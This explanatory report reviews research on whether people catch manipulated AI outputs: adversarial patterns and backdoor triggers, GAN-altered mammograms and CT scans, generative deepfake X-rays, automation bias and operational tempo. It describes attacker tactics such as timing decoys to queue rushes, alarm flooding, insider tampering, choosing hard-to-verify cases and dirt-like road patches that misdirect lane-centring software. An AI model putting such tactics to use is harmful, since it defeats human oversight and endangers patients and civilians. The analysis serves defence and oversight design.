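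Attacks, sensor faults and ordinary errors look alike because the analyst sees each of them as a box, a label and a confidence score. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists "natural adversarial examples" among unintentional failures. These are unaltered inputs that happen to fool a model, and they can produce the same label that an attacker planned. Ordinary errors are also far more common than known attacks, so a team that assumes a bug or a bad picture will usually be right.

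To find the cause, investigators have to run the case again. For that they need the raw sensor data, a digital fingerprint of the model and its settings, the model's output, a record of what the screen showed and a record of what the person did. If a truck went undetected, these could point to the following causes:

| Cause | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the display | The model's output contains a box, but the screen record doesn't |
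| Someone changed the model or threshold | The fingerprint is wrong, and the approved version finds the truck |
| Sensor fault | The same defect runs through other frames, or another sensor disagrees |
| Adversarial pattern or backdoor trigger | The approved version misses the truck until someone digitally removes the mark |
| Ordinary error | The approved version misses similar trucks that have no mark in common |

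An adversarial pattern and a backdoor trigger are hard to tell apart, because removing either one restores the detector's box around the truck. Retraining the detector without the suspect data can help distinguish them. The retrained detector should find the truck if the cause was a backdoor, but an adversarial pattern may still fool it. Investigators should also try a random pattern of the same size, as in the tests of roof patches.

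The records can mislead too. If an insider substitutes old footage before it reaches the recorder, the "raw" file will contain that old footage, and only a separate camera or a witness could reveal the substitution.

Many systems save data only for events such as alerts or confirmations. A missed truck triggers neither, so the team also has to keep footage in which the detector found nothing. Keeping all of it is expensive, but footage deleted after 30 days can't help explain a drift that took six months to notice. A small random sample, stored for longer, would at least let investigators run old frames through the current detector and current frames through the old one.

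## Whether people can see that an input has been altered

The analyst on shift has only the picture, without the records and ample time that investigators have after a truck is missed. A team's earliest chance to catch an altered input is therefore for someone to look at it and notice. Researchers have mostly tested whether people notice under favourable conditions, where they see the raw input and know that some of it may be fake.

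Whether people notice an alteration depends heavily on what the attacker changed. If the change fools only the model, a picture of a truck still looks like a truck to a person, and the model's wrong label contradicts what the person sees. But if the attacker changes the content itself, for instance by adding a tumour to a scan, the person and the model receive the same false evidence.

### Changes that fool only the model

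In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) suggest that a specialist may easily notice when invisible noise has misled a model, because the model's diagnosis won't match what the scan shows. This requires the specialist to compare the two, and the case to be clear enough to judge by eye. Even then, the specialist sees only that the diagnosis is wrong, and may well put it down to an ordinary error rather than an attack.

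Models can go wrong on a normal-looking image partly because they use details that people ignore. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms by varying amounts and gave the same 720 examinations to ten radiologists and five neural networks. With soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. Much of the fine detail the networks relied on lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. An attacker might therefore alter that detail without changing those areas, although the study did not test attacks. With microcalcifications, tiny white specks that can indicate cancer, both the radiologists and the networks did worse when the images were blurred.

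*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people can often predict how a model will mislabel an adversarial image, and suggested that they might help defend against such attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and models was weak, and that it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options.

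### Subtle changes that also shift human judgement

Changes designed to mislead models can also affect people to some extent. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs altered to mislead ten image models. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing of the image. Participants then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 steps on a 256-level scale. Changes of this size are visible, but anyone with time to look would still see a cat as a cat.

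Any pattern laid over a photograph might cause people to make mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same patterns upside down, which had almost no effect on the models. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants did worse on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 did worse on them than on photographs with the upside-down patterns. In another test, participants chose between two wrong answers for a photograph, such as one of an aeroplane altered to make the models classify it as a dog. They picked the attacker's answer more often than chance would predict.

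*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in these brief exposures, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down pattern. Cohen's d, which measures an effect against the spread of the results, was 0.66, usually considered medium. In a version with no time limit, 50 other people misclassified 13.5% of the altered cat and dog pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suspect that the pattern caused some of this difference by covering useful parts of the picture.

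They then tried much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, in three experiments with about 390 people each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In one experiment, participants chose as the attacker intended on 52% of trials when the changes were two steps, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 85.3% for a neural network. Cohen's d for two-step changes was about 0.2 in all three experiments, a small effect.

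These results are informative about human vision but give little reason to worry about an analyst's check. When shown a single altered photograph, participants seldom misclassified it, even with changes of 16 steps. The larger effect depended on an exposure of only 63 milliseconds, and an analyst who spends just seven seconds on a picture sees it for more than 100 times as long.

### Altered mammograms

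Attackers who change the content have a much better chance of fooling both the model and the person. Zhou and colleagues trained image generators to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from mammograms of patients with cancer. They first tested the altered images on a diagnostic model, counting only those it had classified correctly before the change.

| Change | Images the model had classified correctly | Altered versions that fooled it |
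|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 (95.5%) |
| Cancer added | 319 | 209 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 | 251 (69.1%) |

The model may have correctly identified what the altered images showed, even though its results were wrong for these patients. It separated apparent cancers from apparently healthy tissue better in the fake images than in the real ones, scoring 0.94 against 0.82 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A model that classifies images more accurately would therefore not necessarily resist this attack.

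Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real, fake or impossible to tell. They did not make a diagnosis or see the model's answer. There were five sessions:

1. 100 real images, which the radiologists knew were real.
2. Another 100 real images, with no information about whether any were fake.
3. 436 images, half of them fake.
4. Training with 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two.
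5. 440 new images, half of them fake.

The second session shows that suspicion can lead radiologists to doubt real images. The set contained no fakes, but three of the radiologists failed to recognise 40% or more of the images as real. One of the three, Reader 4, recognised 60% of real images in that session and 94% in the third, perhaps because there were now fakes to compare them with.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Fakes identified before training | After | Real images recognised before training | After |
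|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| Reader 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| Reader 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| Reader 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Reader 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the fakes, or 46% on average. Training clearly helped only Reader 3, who caught many more fakes and rejected few real images. Reader 2 also caught more fakes but recognised far fewer real images, which suggests that this reader became more willing to call any image fake rather than better at telling the two apart. Reader 1 recognised fewer real images and barely improved at spotting fakes, and Reader 5 became worse at spotting fakes. Average accuracy over all images was about 64% both before and after training.

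Zhou and colleagues are more positive about the training, and argue that a few extra false alarms may be acceptable if radiologists miss fewer attacks. That is a fair trade for Reader 3, but Reader 2 would have sent about half of all real mammograms for further checks. The training was minimal. The radiologists looked at the examples alone and nobody explained what to look for, so better teaching might help more.

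Taking longer did not seem to help either. In the third session, Reader 4 spent about seven seconds on each image and was the most accurate, while Reader 5 spent about 19 seconds and was the least accurate. This is weak evidence about the effect of time, because there were only five readers and the slowest was also the least experienced.

Detection rates could well be lower in a clinic than in this study. Half the study's images were fake, and the radiologists only had to judge authenticity, whereas in routine work they look for cancer and have little reason to suspect forgery. However, a clinic also has the patient's earlier scans and medical history, which the study withheld. These could expose a fake tumour by showing no earlier sign of it, unless the attacker had altered them too.

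### CT scans before and after a warning

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) made the task more like routine work by asking radiologists for a diagnosis without mentioning tampering. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience each read 80 lung scans, at about ten minutes per scan. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed tumours from another 30.

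The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours, and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy (the detailed results table gives 90%). They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Afterwards, only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise in a single scan. People concentrating on one task often overlook something unusual in plain sight, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest that this happened here.

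They then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered, with instructions to look for fake and removed tumours.

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

The paper also gives post-warning rates of 70% and 90%, apparently because those averages include a diagnostic model that the attack fooled every time. The post-warning figures are rough, as each comes from three radiologists reading five scans.

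The warning helped much more with added tumours, probably because an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine. After a removal, the reader has to notice that an ordinary-looking patch of lung is false. The radiologists recognised only two of the 30 real removals they assessed, and reported five more in places where nobody had removed anything. The image cell's analyst faces the same problem when a truck is missing from the screen.

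A warning can also leave people too unsure to act. The radiologists had little confidence in their judgements about tampering, and Mirsky and colleagues expect that many would not report a suspicion they thought was probably wrong.

Crude forgeries were much easier to detect. When a program pasted tumours from other patients into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours had noise that didn't match the rest of the scan, and they cut across the surrounding anatomy. The more sophisticated method avoids these flaws by generating tissue to fit its surroundings.

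### Current image generators

Mirsky et al. and Zhou et al. had to train their own generators on medical images. General-purpose generators can now produce convincing scans without such training, so the earlier results are an outdated guide to image quality.

Tordjman and co-authors (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 154 X-rays, half of them made with GPT-4o. The radiologists first diagnosed the images and rated their quality without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven said some images looked artificial. Once they knew about the fakes, they sorted real from artificial images with 75% accuracy, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), years of experience made no difference. The fakes often had overly smooth bones and overly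 symmetrical lungs. Radiologists could learn to look for these signs, but a newer generator may not produce them.

Those X-rays were entirely artificial, whereas an attacker who tampers with a patient's record would more likely edit a real one. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using newer models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the X-rays generated from a written description, but only 34.0% of those a model made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake.

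Radiologists were much better at spotting edited X-rays when they could compare them with real ones. Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed each one again beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84% for Google's. But they knew that exactly one of the two was fake, which a radiologist at work wouldn't know, and guessing would have given 50%.

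In the most discouraging result, researchers could not, on average, tell altered research images from real ones. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the apparent findings in photographs of tumours and of western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. They mixed 52 altered images with the 52 originals and showed them to 24 researchers with doctorates, who called 38.5% of the altered images fake and also 38.5% of the real ones. The best of three commercial detection programs scored 0.79 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

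Luo and colleagues typically needed five to ten attempts to get a usable forgery, and they discarded the failures. This makes their test harder than one that includes every generated image, but a real attacker would also discard failures. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the original, uncropped images with each submission, and peer reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a tumour that grew impossibly fast, instead of digital flaws.

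Fakes made up half of the images in the tests by Luo and Tordjman, and 80% in Wang and colleagues' main test. If only one X-ray in 1,000 were an edited fake (a hypothetical figure), radiologists who performed as they did for Wang and colleagues would catch 34 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 X-rays. They would also wrongly flag about 7,600 real images, so only about one warning in 220 would be correct. In practice, they would probably catch fewer than 34 fakes, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

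It is more reliable to have the scanner digitally sign each image as it is taken, as Mirsky and colleagues and RSNA both recommend. The standard file format for medical scans already allows signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital system use them. For the image cell, a signature on the drone footage would expose the editing if someone had removed a truck, but it would not expose an inflatable truck in a field, because the photograph would be genuine.

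## How reliance on automation affects the detection of errors

Radiologists asked to sort real scans from fake ones know to be suspicious. An analyst who confirms the boxes a detector draws on an image has less reason to be suspicious, because the detector is usually right. Whether the analyst catches a manipulated output depends on how closely they still monitor the detector and how much weight they give its answer when it conflicts with the image.

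### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of automation that is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. A complacent analyst stops scanning the raw footage because the detector seldom misses anything. An analyst with automation bias looks at a haystack that the detector has boxed and labeled as a vehicle, and confirms it as a vehicle because of the label.

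Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

Either habit can produce an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The students in Skitka's flying task made this error when their aid failed to announce an event. Automation bias can also produce an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It is often impossible to tell which habit caused an omission. The analyst may not have looked at the road, or may have looked and taken the missing box as evidence that the road was empty.

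### Sensitivity and criterion

A person who checks a machine's outputs can err by accepting a manipulated one or challenging a sound one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, explains these errors with two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well the person tells manipulated outputs from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before objecting.

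The standard model assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion, that manipulated outputs arouse more on average, and that both kinds vary along bell curves of the same width. If H is the share of manipulated outputs that the person challenges and F is the share of sound ones, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

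In an invented example, 10 of a detector's 10,000 outputs are manipulated, and an analyst catches 70% of those and challenges 5% of the sound ones. The analyst makes 7 correct challenges and about 500 mistaken ones, so about one challenge in 72 is correct. The analyst tells manipulated outputs from sound ones fairly well, with a d′ of 0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 2.17. But someone who is wrong in 71 of every 72 challenges will probably start to ask for more evidence before objecting. The table shows what happens if the analyst's criterion rises while sensitivity stays the same.

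| Sound outputs challenged | Manipulated outputs caught | Total challenges | Challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 of 10 | 507 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 4.4 of 10 | 104 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 of 10 | 12 | 15% |

The analyst in the bottom row wastes far less of everyone's time but misses more than 80% of the manipulated outputs. Colleagues who see only the challenges might well think this analyst is the best of the three.

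Where the criterion should be depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the share of outputs that are manipulated, the analyst should object once the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a manipulated output as from a sound one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of challenging a sound output) / (cost of accepting a manipulated one)

The analyst who challenges 5% of sound outputs uses a β of about 3.4. With p at 0.001, that criterion is right if accepting a manipulated output is about 300 times as harmful as a wasted check. A strike on the wrong building surely does more harm than that. For one phishing email the ratio is less clear, and a high criterion could be sensible.

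### Errors that people rarely see

When manipulated outputs are rare, people make few correct challenges even if their behaviour stays the same, and rarity also seems to change their behaviour. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search images, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a target more often as it becomes rarer. He was discussing breast screening, where about 0.4% of those screened have cancer. Software that removed half of the scans beforehand would at most double that to 0.8%, so readers would still hardly ever see a cancer. In the example above, manipulated outputs are rarer still, at 0.1%.

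Either a rising criterion or a habit of ending the search sooner would explain the extra misses. Laboratory results are hard to apply to an attack because studying rare errors would take too many participants or cases. If 27 people each read 40 cases and one case in 1,000 were manipulated, the whole group would see about one manipulated case. Experimenters therefore make the machine wrong in a third or a half of cases, which gives participants many more chances to become suspicious than an analyst would have.

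### Automation that never varies

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

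After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system varied. When watching for faults was the only task, this difference disappeared and participants caught failures very efficiently with either kind of system. This supports the view that complacency depends on having other work to do at the same time. It also suggests that giving an analyst a second job makes them more likely to miss a detector's failures, a problem that won't be visible until the detector fails.

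Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the set-up more fully in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report on 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The system caught 14 (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability. The researchers had told everyone that the system was imperfect and that they were responsible for whatever it missed. Participants whose system varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, but detection stayed low in the group whose system had constant reliability.

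Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 faults or nine. This is surprising because the less reliable system missed seven faults every ten minutes. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that people relaxed because of the system's predictability rather than its good performance. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic detection. The constant group improved but still performed worse than the others.

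A detector's consistent performance, which would please most engineers, can make its operators complacent. An attacker who interferes only with the detection of one truck, leaving ordinary performance unchanged, benefits from any such complacency.

An insider might instead gradually lower a system's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analysed how people responded to an unannounced decline like this while inspecting smartphone screens for scratches. It measured the loss of reliability at which people had a 50% chance of reporting a failure. That threshold fell as people spent longer with the aid, meaning they came to report smaller losses. But in the middle and later parts of the task, it remained higher when the aid had started at 90% reliability than in the other condition.

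People who see one case at a time can miss even a large defect in a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who then examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one false alert learns something about that patient but very little about how often the model is wrong.

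### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

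| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating isn't always the suggested one, so these figures are an upper limit on the chance that a person acts on the machine's error, which is the last factor in the formula for a wrong action. The limit is about 0.80 for the inexperienced group and 0.55 for the very experienced group. Experience made more difference when the false suggestion exaggerated the finding. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow such suggestions.

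These rates may not carry over to a clinic. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors could make the effect weaker or stronger. Frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so they might find a single false suggestion even harder to resist if it came from a system with a long good record.

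Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI support lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. In a Milan experiment mentioned in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately manipulated recommendations in about a third of cases, far fewer than one might expect from the table.

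### Cancers that the software did not mark

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study always saw a suggestion. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues examined what happens when a machine fails to mark something. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms unaided, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked.

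AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the cancers an AI tool missed, the median reader found 71% without the tool and 39% with it. But the tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Of the healthy cases it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it.

In both sets, readers called back fewer patients when they had the tool, which looks more like a higher criterion than a loss of sensitivity (d′). Pooling the two sets gives a very rough estimate that the criterion rose by 0.68 and d′ fell by 0.31. The eye-tracking results fit this interpretation. On the missed cancers, readers with the tool fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in cancers found, which suggests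 that readers often looked at the image almost as usual and then decided that nothing was wrong.

Marks with low scores may also have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. The tool marked three areas but scored none above 35 out of 100, and only two readers marked anything when using it. If so, an attacker who lowered a tumour's score could presumably reassure readers about the tumour too.

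The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and chose cases in which the software had erred. But the effect is in the same direction as in Skitka's experiment, and both results are directly relevant to the image cell. When a box is missing, the analyst may take its absence as evidence that nothing is there, as well as losing the software's help.

### Physicians and a language model's errors

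Training people about AI seems likely to help them detect its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

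| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered recommendations. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, they must have lowered the reasoning score in the other three by about 28 points. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

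The trial shows that these trained physicians were still vulnerable. It can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained comparison group. In a later trial, on-screen accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. An attacker who gets a false report to the analyst through a respected colleague might therefore be as effective as one who corrupts the detector.

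### Identifying aircraft and deciding whether to fire

Security decisions have received less study than medical ones. The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. A control group received no recommendation.

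Participants who received a random recommendation switched their answer 23% of the time. A random recommendation between two options should contradict a person's first answer about half the time, so if participants switched only when contradicted, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI into one index, and estimated how the chance of switching answers after AI advice varied with it. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners avoid AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts come closest to relying on it the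 right amount.

The curve is plausible, but the analysis counts switches without separating good advice from bad. A switching rate of 16% could mean that experts judged the advice well or that they were stubborn. There were also few respondents at the top of the scale, with only 25 of 9,016 fully correct on both knowledge questions.

A bigger problem for applying these results to the military is that participants could hardly do the task. In five practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so it was reasonable for them to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but trained personnel should have much better reason to keep their first answer. The data are consistent with this, as each extra correct practice answer went with about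 one percentage point less switching.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on two experiments. According to the Houston Herald, 135 people in one and 423 in the other controlled a simulated armed drone and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then commented on their choice, and they could change it. Its advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that the robot had limited abilities and might be wrong.

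UC Merced's *Study* reports that participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time, and their final choices only about 50%. Someone who always followed random advice would also end up at 50%. The participants may have followed the advice less often than that, since changing right answers more readily than wrong ones would have the same effect, but as a group they lost all the accuracy that their own judgement had added. They seem to have taken the decisions seriously, as they indicated in interviews afterwards. Before the task, they had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

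Random advice is right half the time, but an attacker can make advice wrong more often than that. Suppose that people who are right 70% of the time on their own defer to the machine in half of their disagreements with it (an invented rate). If the machine is wrong on every case the attacker selects, people's accuracy on those cases falls to 35%.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct advice from machines. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and left the others with their usual resources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model, 74% without it, and 92% for the model working alone. The physicians with access evidently missed a lot of good advice, but the trial did not establish whether they asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their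 first impressions.

Deference to automation can be hard to find in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program trained to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't did little better than chance. Nobody planted errors in that trial, so it doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught.

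Visible errors also reduce reliance. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more distrustful after seeing a system fail, even if it was normally very reliable. The players in the trivia experiment also became more distrustful of their assistant once they saw its wrong answers.

Simply telling a team to trust its machines less would therefore be a mistake. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Sánchez suggests that this kind of help works because the software points to a spot that the radiologist can easily check, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. He has not tested this idea, but it would explain both the Swedish result and the physicians' failure to benefit from GPT-4.

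If a team stops using its machine, its members may also be out of practice. In four Polish clinics, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics introduced AI support. The comparison covers only the three months before and after the change, so a different mix of patients could partly explain the drop.

### When the attacker chooses the cases

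Almost all of these experiments place the machine's errors without regard to which ones people would catch. An attacker may be able to choose errors that people are more likely to miss. In a hypothetical case, an analyst catches 90% of false detections in clear pictures and 20% in poor ones. If the errors are split evenly between the two, the analyst catches 55% of them. If an attacker acts only when the picture is poor, the analyst catches 20%, and the team could not have learned this from a test that reported only the average.

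Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when they find it harder to verify an answer. These results apply more strongly to deliberate attacks than to accidents, because an attacker looks for cases where errors are hard to detect (low d′, in signal detection terms). A team can't compensate by lowering its criterion for reporting an error in those cases alone unless it knows which they are.

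The findings on missing marks apply to attacks almost unchanged, because an unmarked picture looks the same to the analyst after an attack as after an ordinary miss. Evidence that people correct their reliance after visible errors is little reassurance, because an attacker can avoid visible errors, as attackers who exploit trust do. The attacker also largely controls how rare manipulated outputs are, and may need only one in 10,000.

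An attacker can control only some of the conditions of an attack. An enemy who has to move one truck along one road can wait for dusk or bad weather, but can't swap that truck for one the analyst would find harder to recognise. An outsider also usually can't choose who is on duty, so the experienced radiologists would probably keep their advantage over the inexperienced ones in an attack, unless an insider who draws up the rota puts a beginner on duty.

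## How operational tempo limits human checking

Even an analyst who distrusts the detector and knows what a decoy looks like needs time to check each box. The *operational tempo*, the rate at which a team must make decisions, limits that time. When the tempo is too high, people miss manipulated outputs that they have the skill to catch, and an attacker may be able to choose when that happens.

### How many items one analyst can check

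Suppose an analyst takes 45 seconds to do a full check, which means opening the whole frame and comparing it with an earlier picture of the same road. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An analyst who never pauses can do 3,600 / 45 = 80 full checks an hour. If 240 items arrive every hour, the analyst can fully check at most a third of them, or spend 15 seconds on each.

If a full check catches 90% of false items, fully checking a third of all items catches 30% of the false ones. A 15-second look at every item is better only if it catches more than 30%, which it might for a box around a haystack but perhaps not for a good decoy. Most analysts would sensibly start with the boxes the detector is least sure of, so a decoy with a high confidence score would never get a full check. If analysts picked items at random, the decoy would have a one-in-three chance of being fully checked.

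Delays begin well before the analyst reaches full capacity, because items arrive in clumps. If they arrive at random moments and every check takes equally long, the average wait before a check begins is

W = ρ / (2μ(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of checks the analyst can make in an hour, and ρ is the share of that capacity in use. When μ is 80, the wait is about one minute if 60 items arrive per hour, seven minutes if 76 arrive, and half an hour if 79 arrive. At higher rates, the queue grows for as long as the rush lasts.

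Fatigue lowers μ. If a tired analyst needs 60 seconds for each check, capacity falls to 60 an hour, and a workload that used to cause a one-minute wait now produces a queue that keeps growing. Batch approval lets the analyst clear the queue without checking each item. If the display lets the analyst select 20 boxes and confirm them with one click, the log records 20 human confirmations, just as it would after 15 minutes of careful work. A supervisor who counts confirmations will think the analyst is keeping up.

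Daily averages can hide this problem. Suppose 60 items an hour arrive for 22 hours of the day and 240 an hour for the other two. The average is 75 an hour, which appears manageable with one analyst on duty at a time. But 320 items are waiting when the rush ends, and the cell can check only 20 items an hour beyond the new arrivals, so it needs another 16 hours to clear them. An enemy who knows when the rush comes, perhaps because the enemy's own offensive starts it, can send the decoys or the truck then. An insider can look at the queue to see when it is long, and alarm flooding can create a rush at any hour.

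### A swerve that is faster than the driver

A driver supervising a self-steering car has only one machine to check, but may have less time than a person needs to react. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied automated lane centring, which finds the lane lines in a camera image and steers the car between them. They designed road patches with markings that resemble dirt. The driver can still see the real lane lines, but the software detects a lane that bends to one side and follows it.

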